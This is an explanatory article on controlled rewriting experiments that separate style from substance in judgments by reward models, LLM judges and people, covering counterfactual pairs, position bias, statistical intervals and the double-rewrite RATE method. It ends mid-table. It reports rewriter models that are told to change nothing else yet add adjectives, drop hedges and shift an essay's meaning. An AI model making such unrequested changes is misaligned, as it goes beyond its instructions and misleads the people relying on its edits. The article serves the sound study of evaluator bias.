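# Controlled rewriting experiments that separate style from substance in evaluators' judgments

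## Why style and substance have to be separated, and what an effect of style means

A controlled rewriting experiment measures how much an answer's presentation affects an evaluator's judgment of it. The experimenter changes one feature of the presentation, such as its length or use of bullet points, keeps the claims the same, and compares the judgments of the two versions. Most such experiments use answers written by language models. People, other language models and purpose-built scoring models judge enormous numbers of these answers, and their judgments affect which models rank highest and how developers train the next ones.

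An example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows why style has to be separated from substance. A scoring model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B rated three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which explained that the cat, alive and dead at once until someone looks, illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A wrong answer that differed only in replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", a link between the states of separate particles, scored 4.47. A longer answer with the same error and an added closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics scored 4.66. The error lowered the score by 0.01 and the added clause raised it by 0.19, so a wrong answer ranked first.

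One hand-picked example can't show how often this happens. This example also changes more than length, because the extra clause makes a small claim of its own. Measuring this properly requires many answers, each in versions that differ in only one respect.

### Evaluators, votes and scores

People, LLM judges and reward models do most of the judging. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In mid-2026, Arena reported a total of more than 82 million votes. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose between two. A reward model is a model trained on past preferences to give any answer a numerical score.

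The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers use that score both to train a language model, adjusting it through reinforcement learning until its answers score higher, and to select the best of several candidate answers. If the score rises with length regardless of content, both uses will yield longer answers. A newer type, the generative reward model, falls between an LLM judge and a reward model that only returns a score. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one that lists the differences between two answers and derives criteria from them before choosing the better one.

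The raw material for much of this is pairwise preference data: a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which one won. To turn wins and losses into numbers, statisticians use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}},\qquad \text{where } p_i=e^{r_i}.$$

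The score $r_i$ is the logarithm of the strength. On a leaderboard, the competitors are whole language models, and their scores are estimated by logistic regression on the votes. For a reward model, the competitors are single answers. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) gives the usual training objective, which is to minimize the average negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the answer people chose in each pair.

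Suppose the cat answers' scores lie on this scale. The longer wrong answer scores 4.66 − 4.48 = 0.18 higher than the correct one. Since $e^{-0.18}$ is about 0.835, its probability of winning is 1/1.835, or roughly 54.5%. The correct answer scores 0.01 higher than the short wrong one, which gives it a 50.25% chance of winning. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so 4.48 is not a mark out of five. Adding 100 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

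Even a lead of 0.18 matters when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of several answers. The developer always picks the answer with the highest score, rather than picking it with a 54.5% chance, so a lead of 0.18 has the same effect as a lead of 5.

Another problem is that preference data records which answer won but not why. Wang and colleagues cite figures for open preference datasets in which the longer answer won 56% to 63% of the comparisons. A reward model that could see only which answer was longer would fit such data best by giving the longer answer a fixed bonus equal to the logarithm of its odds of winning, which is ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24, at the low end of that range and ln(0.63/0.37), or about 0.53, at the high end. Training reinforces this bonus because length predicts the winner. The percentages don't show whether people voted for the length itself or for the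 additional facts that longer answers often contain.

### Why average scores mislead

Subtracting an evaluator's average score for plain answers from its average for polished ones can overestimate or underestimate how much the evaluator favors polish. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the naive method.

Suppose an evaluator gives 2 points to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, and ignores formatting. If 80% of the polished answers are correct but only 50% of the plain ones, the polished group averages 1.6 and the plain group 1.0. The gap of 0.6 looks like a preference for polish, even though the evaluator has none. Now suppose the proportions are reversed and the evaluator adds a bonus of 0.6 for polish. Both groups then average 1.6, so the comparison misses a real bias. Collecting more answers would not help in either case, because the two groups would still differ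 in their share of correct answers.

Such mixtures are likely in real data. Reber and colleagues describe someone who wants to measure how a reward model responds to sentiment, using a dataset in which the very negative texts also have more typos and sloppier formatting. The difference in average score between positive and negative texts would then reflect the typos and formatting as well as the sentiment. Differences between language models create the same problem. Liu and colleagues object that earlier benchmarks for reward models often took the better answer in each pair from a stronger language model and the worse one from a weaker model. A reward model could do well on those pairs by recognising the style of strong models, without detecting any errors.

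Leaderboards have the same problem when they score whole models. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes a model A that is accurate but terse, and a model B that is less accurate but writes long, well-formatted answers. A single score per model can't show which of these qualities earned the votes. One remedy is to measure part of the substance directly. Arena has added a ranking that combines votes with labels for factual accuracy, which have a default weight of 25%. This makes it harder for an inaccurate model to reach the top, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining 75% is a response to presentation.

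The naive method's error is large enough to matter in practice. Reber and colleagues compared the naive method with estimates from rewritten answers on several reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark at the time. The naive estimates were much larger for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment.

### Two versions of the same answer

The effect of a treatment, such as polish, on a given case is the difference between two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it. This standard statistical definition goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 thesis, and Donald Rubin later extended it to data from outside randomised experiments.

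Applied to answers, the treatment is a style feature. Let $x$ be a prompt and $R$ the evaluator's score. Let $y(1)$ be an answer with the feature and $y(0)$ the same answer without it, alike in every other respect. For that one answer the effect of the feature is $R(x,y(1)) - R(x,y(0))$. The average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over a population of prompts and answers:

$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\big].$$

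Capital letters denote randomly drawn prompts and answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. If the longer and shorter wrong answers about the cat differed only in length, they would form a counterfactual pair, and the effect of length would be 0.19 for that prompt and that evaluator. Estimating an average treatment effect requires many such pairs.

The same notation locates the error in the naive method. Write $W=1$ for answers that came polished and $W=0$ for those that came plain, and leave out the prompt for brevity. The naive gap then splits into two parts:

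$$\mathbb{E}[R(Y(1))\mid W{=}1]-\mathbb{E}[R(Y(0))\mid W{=}0]$$
$$=\;\mathbb{E}[R(Y(1))-R(Y(0))\mid W{=}1]\;+\;\Big(\mathbb{E}[R(Y(0))\mid W{=}1]-\mathbb{E}[R(Y(0))\mid W{=}0]\Big).$$

The term before the plus sign is a true effect, the amount by which polish raises the scores of the answers that have it. The term in brackets is the head start, or how much higher the polished answers, if their polish had been removed, would have scored than the plain ones. For the evaluator that ignored formatting, the effect was 0 and the head start was 0.6. For the evaluator with the hidden bonus, the effect was 0.6 and the head start was −0.6.

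In medicine, a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, so one of the two outcomes is never observed. An evaluator, however, can score both versions of an answer. The dataset lacks only the second version, which someone has to write, and a writer who sets out to remove the polish may also fix a typo or drop a fact. The difficulty is therefore producing a version that differs only in the intended respect.

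Even a perfect set of pairs gives only an average effect, which can hide opposite effects on different kinds of answers. Headings might raise the score of a long installation guide and lower that of a two-line condolence note by the same amount. Over equal numbers of each, the average effect would be zero even though the evaluator reacts strongly to headings. The average also depends on which answers are included. Reber and colleagues distinguish the effect among answers that already have a feature from the effect among answers that lack it, and they find that the two can differ substantially. For bullet points, the first is the average effect of having them in answers that already use them, and the second is the average effect of adding them to answers written without them.

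The treatment also needs a definition, because "longer" might mean more facts, more examples or repeated sentences, and an evaluator could respond differently to each. Reber and colleagues point out that an instruction to make an answer more helpful produces different rewrites from an instruction to make it more helpful by adding relevant information, so experiments using the two instructions measure different things.

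### Older relatives and present methods

Social scientists worked this way long before language models existed. In a 1960 matched-guise study, Wallace Lambert and three co-workers had bilingual men read the same passage in French and English, so that listeners' ratings would reflect the language and not the voice or the message (recounted in Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises*). Audit studies do something similar with applications. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) sent employers fictitious résumés under randomly assigned names, and the White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* later applied the matched-guise method to language models, showing them texts in African American or standard English and asking for predictions about the speakers.

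Three main methods are used to separate style from substance. In a rewriting experiment, a person, a rule or a language model produces a second version of an answer with one feature changed, and the evaluator judges both. A factorial design combines features, for instance by writing both right and wrong answers in plain and polished forms, so that the evaluator sees every combination. Regression leaves the answers as they are and adds measurements of style to the statistical model of the votes. This is easy to run on millions of comparisons, but Li and colleagues concede that features nobody measured can still bias the results.

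Results from these methods become outdated quickly. In 2024, the reward model with the best overall score on RM-Bench, a factorial design, picked the right answer only 46.6% of the time when the wrong one had the more elaborate style, compared with 50% for guessing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reported 86.5% on the same comparisons for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 93.5% for an experimental version with additional training data.

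A high score on one benchmark does not, however, show that style has no effect on a reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that had reached 86.5%, on school mathematics problems with correct answers in a shorter and a wordier form. In all five, how often the correct answer beat a wrong one changed with the correct answer's length. An older model favoured the wordy form, while several newer ones penalised it, sometimes so much that they scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. Fein and colleagues suggest that training data curated against wordiness can overcorrect, turning a bias towards wordy answers into a bias against them.

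All of this assumes that style can be told apart from substance, but people disagree about where the line falls, partly because good presentation may itself be evidence of quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a distortion to correct for is partly a matter of interpretation. As working definitions, substance here means what an answer claims, including whether it is correct and complete, and a style feature is a property of presentation such as length, formatting or tone. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction for their generative reward model, calling a difference "material" if it bears on factual correctness, sound reasoning or an explicit requirement of the prompt, and "immaterial" if it concerns length, decorative formatting or filler that the prompt didn't ask for. Under either definition, numbering the steps of a recipe is a change of style if nobody asked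 for numbers, but a cook who keeps losing their place might reasonably consider the numbered version a better answer.

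## Making two versions of one answer and scoring the choice between them

The easiest way to make the second version of a counterfactual pair is to run a script that strips the markup. The script deletes the asterisks around bold words, the hash signs before headings and the dashes before list items, but keeps every word in its original order. Without its bullets, a list often reads as a series of fragments, and a flattened table no longer shows which figure belongs to which column. An evaluator who prefers the original may just dislike the fragments.

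In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers from seven language models and picked out those with a given pattern, such as bold text, a list, an emoji or a link. They then paired each answer with a version that had the pattern removed, making 200 pairs for each pattern. Removing bold formatting takes away only emphasis, but removing a link also takes away a source that the reader could have followed.

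Other experiments insert text instead of removing it. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used fixed templates to add several of their features, such as a closing note that the response had been carefully revised, while keeping the original answer identical, character for character. To add citations, they had a language model choose where to put an invented reference and leave the surrounding prose unchanged. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) describes a smaller edit, in which a model inserts exactly one word from a supplied list.

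Insertions are a problem because they can carry information. An invented reference is a false claim about the literature, and a note that 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful is evidence about its quality. Notes of that kind cut the average score from one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, from 5.84 to 4.28 out of 10. Xu and colleagues considered the objection that the judge was weighing evidence sensibly. They asked people to compare 250 pairs for each of four kinds of insertion, and the average ratings stayed within 0.04 of "equivalent" on a five-point scale. This only partly answers the objection, because the human raters could see that the answer was the same in both versions, while the judge scored one version at a time.

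A script can't change tone or jargon, so experimenters ask a language model to rewrite the answer and use the prompt to limit what it changes. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) prompts the model to make a wrong answer sound certain without changing its core claim, or to put a wrong mathematical solution in textbook format without fixing its errors. *BiasScope* (2026) gives the model more freedom to edit the reasoning and emphasis, as long as the final answer stays the same word for word. The argument leading to that answer may therefore gain or lose steps.

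In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote both answers in a comparison for their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. They started with two answers, one of which people had preferred, then weakened or removed the feature being tested in the better answer and added it to the worse one. This sets style directly against quality, but if the judge changes its verdict, we can't tell how much of the change is due to the removal and how much to the addition. A model that rewrites an answer also leaves its own traces, such as words it often uses and corrected typos, which double rewriting tries to cancel.

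Padding an answer and cutting one test different things. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had a model expand answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts, and separately cut answers of about 485 words to about 182 at sentence boundaries. Padding is meant to leave the substance unchanged, but cutting removes claims, so the original deserves to win over the cut version, and the comparison shows whether an evaluator notices missing content.

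The loosest method is to have a model answer the question again from scratch under a style instruction, which holds only the question constant. An instruction to sound confident may lead the model to drop a true caveat or choose a different example. Soumik concedes the same weakness in pairs that two models wrote independently under matched instructions on depth and style, since one answer may still be more accurate or complete. Comparing answers written from scratch therefore measures the full effect of the instruction, including any changes to the content.

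### Checking the pairs

Each method can fail without anyone noticing, so the pairs need checking before an evaluator sees them. A basic check is whether the target feature changed as intended. In Soumik's set, 16 of the 50 expansions were shorter than the original answers. Soumik kept them and recorded which version was actually longer, so these pairs can still test the effect of length, but not of padding. When a script can't count the feature, people have to check for it. Two doctoral students examined 100 rewritten pairs for Zhou and colleagues and found the intended feature in 95. The rate was lowest for sycophancy, at 13 of 16.

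Establishing that every claim survived the rewrite is harder. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a study of restyled research ideas, listed what had to stay the same, including the research question, mechanism, variables, constraints and methodology. Two annotators then checked 320 pairs. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, annotators saw both versions with the changed words highlighted, but did not know which kind of rewrite they were seeing.

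Language models can do some of this checking. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), which rewrote test questions in the voices of different personas, used one model to check that each rewritten passage still entailed the correct answers. A second model repeated the check, and the paper included the cases where the two models disagreed in its error bars. This check catches facts that the rewrite lost but not facts that it added. Catching additions also requires checking that the original entails every claim in the rewrite.

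A study of human ratings that finds no significant difference may just be too small to detect one. Xu and colleagues had people rate 250 pairs in which a model had altered the wordiness of one answer, on a scale where 3 meant equal quality. The average for overall quality was 2.94, and an ordinary test found no significant difference from 3 ($p=0.086$). They also set a margin of 0.30 in advance, then used one test to see whether they could rule out a true average of 2.70 or lower and another to see whether they could rule out 3.30 or higher. Passing both is positive evidence of equivalence. The standard deviation was 0.55, so the standard error was $0.55/\sqrt{250}\approx 0.035$, and 2.94 is almost seven standard errors above 2.70. This evidence applies to the average and not necessarily to each pair, since 6.3% of the individual ratings still put the altered version below the original.

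Experimenters also need to check correctness, because a rewriter may fix the mistake the experiment depends on. Zhou and colleagues had a stronger model compare the rewritten answers again and kept only the pairs where its choice matched the original human preference, which left between 291 and 397 of the 500 pairs for each rewritten feature. For example, this kind of check removed a pair in which the user had written "I want to argue with you" and a rewrite meant to improve the formatting had turned the worse reply into a useful guide to debating.

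This filter probably makes the bias look smaller than it is. The stronger model is itself an LLM judge, so it will discard a pair when the rewrite improves the content, but also when the added polish alone changes its verdict. The remaining pairs are the ones least likely to mislead a strong judge. The two doctoral students found the order of quality intact in 97 of 100 pairs, but they checked only pairs that had passed the filter. An intact order also doesn't guarantee that the claims are intact, since the better answer can lose a fact and still be better.

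Finally, the experiment has to limit differences in other features, especially length, which changes with almost everything else. When testing features other than length, Zhou and colleagues excluded pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. They applied this cap before rewriting, so the added headings or references could still lengthen one answer. A stricter experiment would measure length again after the rewrite.

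### Presenting the choice

Many evaluators tend to choose the answer in a particular position. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second more than 60% of the time in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026). If the markdown version always comes first, researchers can't tell whether an evaluator prefers markdown or the first position. Soumik's markdown pairs originally had this flaw, and a revision added a copy of each pair with the order reversed.

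Showing every pair in both orders separates the two. Let $s$ be the judge's preference for the markdown version, in log-odds, and $o$ its preference for first place. The log-odds that markdown wins are then

$$\ell_{\text{first}}=s+o,\qquad \ell_{\text{second}}=s-o.$$

Showing the judge the two versions in only one order gives one of these quantities, which is not enough to recover $s$. Showing them in both orders gives both quantities, whose average is $s$ and half of whose difference is $o$. *BayesJudge* (2026) states this result for a judge whose position effect is constant.

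Position bias can vary with the answers being compared. A useful control shows the evaluator two identical answers, so that any preference must come from position or noise. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges called every such pair a tie in both orders, but their verdicts depended on the order once one answer displayed citations. Soumik also found almost no position bias on identical pairs, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro's ties rose from 12 to 54 in 400 ordinary comparisons under a rule that records a tie whenever the two orders disagree. A lack of bias on identical pairs therefore doesn't justify testing other pairs in only one order.

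Evaluators should also be free to declare a tie. Suppose markdown wins 55% of forced choices. The evaluator might have a real preference in every pair, for markdown in 55% and for prose in 45%. Or it might prefer markdown in 10% of pairs and choose at random in the other 90%, which also gives 55%. *BayesJudge* proves that forced choices alone cannot distinguish such cases.

Raters who know that a study is about formatting may look for it or correct for it, so the question should be neutral. Soumik asked which answer the rater would prefer to read and use, and randomised the order separately for each rater. One of the two raters was the study's author, who would have known its purpose. Soumik excluded a third volunteer, who chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Because the order was random, those choices split into 14 for markdown and 16 for prose, so including them would not have created a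 false preference.

When each version is scored separately, as Xu and colleagues did, the judge never sees the contrast between them. The prompt also matters with LLM judges, because telling a judge to ignore formatting makes the experiment a test of whether it follows that instruction.

### Four ways to score the result

Suppose the version with the feature wins $W$ comparisons, loses $L$ and ties $T$, out of $n$. The win rate usually counts a tie as half a win, as Zhang and colleagues do, and Soumik's signed bias score subtracts losses from wins:

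$$\text{win rate}=\frac{W+T/2}{n},\qquad b=\frac{W-L}{n}=2\times\text{win rate}-1.$$

An evaluator with no overall preference has a win rate of 50% and a signed bias score of 0. A score of 0 can occur when every comparison is a tie or when strong preferences split evenly, so the number of ties should appear next to the score.

When the evaluator gives numerical scores, the mean score difference uses more of the information and estimates the average treatment effect directly. However, reward models score on different scales, so the same difference can be minor for one and large for another. In Zhou and colleagues' data, better answers outscored worse ones by an average of 9.15 points with one reward model and 1.44 with another, so a one-point bonus for headings would matter much more with the second. Dividing by the standard deviation of each model's scores makes the differences easier to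 compare. Scores can also be so close to the top of the scale that a favoured feature can't raise them much. Xu and colleagues told their judges that only exceptional answers deserved a 7 or higher, which left room for such an increase.

The rate of accepting wrong answers is the measure closest to what most users care about. It is the share of trials in which the evaluator marks a wrong answer correct or prefers it to a right one. The effect of style is how much that rate rises when the wrong answers are written in the more attractive style.

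Zhou and colleagues use a related measure, the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewrite. It counts changes in one direction only. For one reward model, rewriting made 288 correct verdicts wrong, a rate of about 11%, but it also made 243 wrong verdicts correct. Much of that 11% may be general disturbance from the rewriting, with only a slight bias towards the features.

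### How certain the score is

Suppose an experiment has 50 pairs, each made from a different answer, and 40 verdicts favour markdown, 6 favour prose and 4 are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate for markdown is 42/50, or 84%. The signed bias score is $(40-6)/50=0.68$.

To get an interval, give each pair a value $d_i$ of 1, −1 or 0. The mean is 0.68. The squares average 46/50, or 0.92, so the variance is $0.92-0.68^2=0.458$, or 0.467 after the usual small-sample correction of 50/49. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.467/50}\approx 0.097$, and the 95% interval is

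$$0.68\pm 1.96\times 0.097,\quad\text{or about }0.49\text{ to }0.87.$$

The preference is almost certainly real, but its size is quite uncertain. This simple interval is also slightly too narrow in small samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many methods on fewer than 100 items and recommends the Bonett–Price interval for paired yes-or-no data. This method adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, then does the same kind of calculation, giving an interval of about 0.46 to 0.85 here.

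A paired test checks whether the evaluator prefers either version. McNemar's test drops the ties and treats the other 46 verdicts as coin tosses. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 40 to 6, in either direction, about three times in ten million.

Pairing also removes a lot of noise. A hard question or a poor answer lowers the scores of both versions, and this shared effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If both versions' scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. At a correlation of 0.9, this is a tenth of the variance from two unrelated sets of answers, so the experiment needs only a tenth as many answers per version for the same precision.

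#### Several versions of one answer

The same dependence becomes a trap when one answer yields several comparisons. Suppose the experimenter rewrites each of 50 answers in five ways and gets 250 verdicts. If a particular answer suits markdown, all five of its verdicts will probably lean that way, so the experiment has much less information than 250 separate answers would provide. The answer and all its versions form a cluster. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error for clustered data, which adds the products of deviations within each cluster to the ordinary variance. With clusters of equal size $m$ and a correlation $\rho$ between verdicts in the same cluster, it reduces to

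$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\text{SE}_{\text{ordinary}}\times\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With five versions and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt3$, so the 250 verdicts give about as much information as 83 independent ones. Miller found larger increases on real tests. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, and 3.05 times on a reading test with many questions per passage.

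Another remedy is to resample whole clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) redraws entire questions, each with all its paraphrases, to see how much the result varies. This method needs many clusters. Arawjo found that most resampling intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 items. The simplest solution is to average all the verdicts on one answer, including both orders, and count the average as one observation.

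Averaging loses detail that a mixed-effects regression can keep. For answer $i$ in trial $t$, let $z_{it}$ be 1 if the markdown version comes first and −1 if it comes second. The model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{markdown wins})}{P(\text{prose wins})}=\alpha+\gamma z_{it}+u_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\tau^2).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the preference for markdown on a typical answer, $\gamma$ is the effect of order, and $u_i$ is the difference between the preference for markdown on answer $i$ and on a typical answer. The spread $\tau$ measures how much the preference varies between answers. The model can also include terms for the topic or the individual rater. This version cannot represent ties, so the analyst must drop them or use a model with three ordered outcomes. Soumik used a similar regression to compare five ways of prompting a judge on the same 400 comparisons. It included a separate term for each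 comparison so that the 2,000 verdicts were not treated as independent.

#### How many pairs a small effect needs

Miller also gives a formula for sample size. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true signed bias score of $\delta$, the number of independent pairs is roughly

$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\text{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}\approx 7.85\times\frac{q-\delta^2}{\delta^2},$$

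where $q$ is the share of pairs that do not end in a tie. Suppose $q$ is 0.8. A score of 0.10, which corresponds to a win rate of 55%, then requires about 620 pairs, and a score of 0.05 requires about 2,500. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the work. With 50 pairs and as few ties as in the example, the experiment can reliably detect only scores of about 0.35 or more. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does power calculations of this kind, and it can also correct for multiple comparisons. That matters in an experiment that tests 20 style features, because about one of them will look significant by chance even if none has any effect.

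Asking a judge about the same pair several times helps less than adding pairs, because it averages out the randomness in the judge's replies but not the differences between answers. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, does not replace repeated asking, and Miller advises against it. For example, a judge that picks markdown 55% of the time on every pair has a signed score of 0.10, but at temperature zero it would pick markdown every time and score 1.

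These calculations assume that the study is about the evaluator's own verdicts. If the study is about what people prefer and an LLM judge stands in for them, adding more pairs doesn't reduce the judge's errors. Arawjo found that tests run on raw judge scores gave too many false positives even when the judge agreed closely with people. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest at values of 0.80 to 0.90 on most measures of agreement, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". The recommended correction is to have people label at least 15 randomly chosen items, then use those labels to estimate and remove the judge's bias.

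## Correcting for changes the rewriter was not asked to make

Collecting more pairs narrows the interval around an estimate, but it can't remove an error that all the pairs share. Using a language model to do the rewriting usually introduces such an error. A model told to make a film review sound negative will probably also correct the spelling and grammar and change the length. If the evaluator rewards correct spelling, the experimenter will mistake that reward for an effect of sentiment.

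Telling a model to change nothing else may not prevent other changes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, with an expert's comments on each. They then compared the models' revisions with the students' own. When the prompt asked only for necessary corrections, the models still used 40% to 87% more adjectives than the drafts and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students, working from the same comments, typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. One model, told to correct only the grammar, dropped the "perhaps" from a student's conclusion that America was not ready for self-driving cars and added a condition under which it would be. The models' edits also moved the essays' meaning in a common direction, so averaging over many essays would not cancel the shift.

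Models often drop hedges such as "perhaps" when they paraphrase. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Between 37.5% and 64% of the scientific paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. An experiment that used such a rewriter to test the effect of headings would also vary how confident the text sounds.

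### Rewriting twice

In a method called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), Reber and colleagues have the model rewrite each answer twice. The first rewrite switches the target feature, and the second switches it back. The evaluator compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so they no longer differ in spelling.

Let $w^i$ be 1 if answer $y^i$ has the feature and 0 if it lacks it, and let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the numbers of answers of each kind. As before, $R$ is the evaluator's score, and the formulas leave out the prompt for brevity. The naive estimator involves no rewriting:

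$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}}=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w^i=1}R(y^i)-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w^i=0}R(y^i).$$

Now write $\text{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that sets the feature to $w$. The single-rewrite estimator averages the difference between each original and its rewrite, always subtracting the version without the feature from the version with it:

$$\tilde\delta^i=\begin{cases}R(y^i)-R(\text{Re}(y^i,0)) & \text{if } w^i=1\\[2pt] R(\text{Re}(y^i,1))-R(y^i) & \text{if } w^i=0.\end{cases}$$

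RATE replaces the original with the rewrite of the rewrite:

$$\delta^i=\begin{cases}R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y^i,0),1))-R(\text{Re}(y^i,0)) & \text{if } w^i=1\\[2pt] R(\text{Re}(y^i,1))-R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y^i,1),0)) & \text{if } w^i=0.\end{cases}$$

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Label each answer as having or lacking the feature.
2. Have a language model switch the feature and leave everything else alone.
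3. Give the model that rewrite and have it switch the feature back.
4. Score both rewrites and compute $\delta^i$.

Averaging $\delta^i$ over the answers that came with the feature estimates the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT). Averaging it over the answers that came without the feature estimates the effect on the untreated (ATU). The overall average treatment effect weights the two by the number of answers in each group:

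$$\widehat{\text{ATE}}=\frac{n_1\,\widehat{\text{ATT}}+n_0\,\widehat{\text{ATU}}}{n_1+n_0}.$$

The second pass is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

One of those reviews shows the correction at work. The target feature was deliberately silly: whether the review starts with a vowel. Reber and colleagues had planted typos in the reviews that did, so this one began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The rewrite began "Great to see some of my favorite stars", and the rewrite of the rewrite restored the "It was" but not the typos. A reward model gave these scores:

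| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The effect of starting with a vowel appears to be −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 with a single rewrite, but it is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 with two. The typos caused the two-point difference.

The formulas also show when a single rewrite gives the wrong estimate. Suppose that the off-target changes raise scores by $b_1$ on average in answers that have the feature and by $b_0$ in answers that lack it, and that these gains simply add to the score. The single-rewrite estimate is then too low by $b_1$ in the first group and too high by $b_0$ in the second. With groups of equal size, the overall error is $(b_0-b_1)/2$. The error is zero if both kinds of answer were equally untidy to begin with. In the vowel data, only one kind of review had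 typos. If cleaning raised the score of each of those reviews by 2 points, the overall estimate would be 1 point too low.

Length is a more realistic case. Reber and colleagues print the scores that the reward model ArmoRM gave to eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit. Four answers were long and four short, and the scores ran from about 0.08 to 0.17. For these eight, the single-rewrite formula gives an average length effect of 0.019 and the double-rewrite formula gives 0.002. Eight answers are far too few for an estimate, but they illustrate why the two formulas differ. One short answer, all in lower case, began "it evolved from the very first first person shooters". Lengthening it raised its score from 0.117 to 0.155, but shortening it again lowered the score only to 0.147. Most of the gain probably came from the rewriter tidying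 the prose, although the shortened version may also have stayed somewhat longer than the original.

The original and the rewrite of the rewrite should agree on the target feature, so a gap between their scores reveals off-target changes. In the vowel example, the gap is 2.0 points. Reber and colleagues made this comparison for a sentiment rewrite of chatbot answers and found that the whole distribution of scores had shifted.

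### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. They divide an answer into the target feature $W$; properties $Z$ that the rewriter never changes, such as the topic; and properties $\xi$ that it may change, such as spelling.

The correction assumes that the rewriter's errors do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The rewriter need not make the same change every time. It may correct typos in nine answers out of ten, as long as the rate is the same when it adds the feature as when it removes it. In the formal version, each pass draws a fresh value of $\xi$ from one fixed distribution, so the rate must also be the same for raw text and for text the model has already rewritten.

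They also assume that the errors add to the score without interacting with the feature:

$$R=R_{W,Z}(W,Z)+R_\xi(\xi).$$

A typo must therefore cost the same number of points in an answer with headings as in one without.

The proof is short. Take an answer that has the feature, and let $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ be the values of $\xi$ after one and two passes. The expected difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta]=R_{W,Z}(1,Z)-R_{W,Z}(0,Z)+\mathbb{E}[R_\xi(\xi'')]-\mathbb{E}[R_\xi(\xi')].$$

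The last two terms are equal because $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ come from the same distribution. This leaves the change in score from switching only the feature, which additivity makes the same for the original answer with its typos. The argument for answers without the feature is symmetrical. If the scores are bounded and the answers are independent draws, the error of the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Reber and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient, and the errors could also cancel in other ways.

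#### A rewriter that loses facts

Shortening and lengthening are unlikely to satisfy the assumption about direction. Suppose an evaluator gives one point per fact and ignores length, so the true effect of length is zero. Every answer starts with five facts. The rewriter drops two facts whenever it shortens an answer. When it lengthens one, it adds only padding, because it no longer has the lost facts.

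| Answer as collected | Facts in the original, the rewrite and the rewrite of the rewrite | Length effect from one rewrite | Length effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
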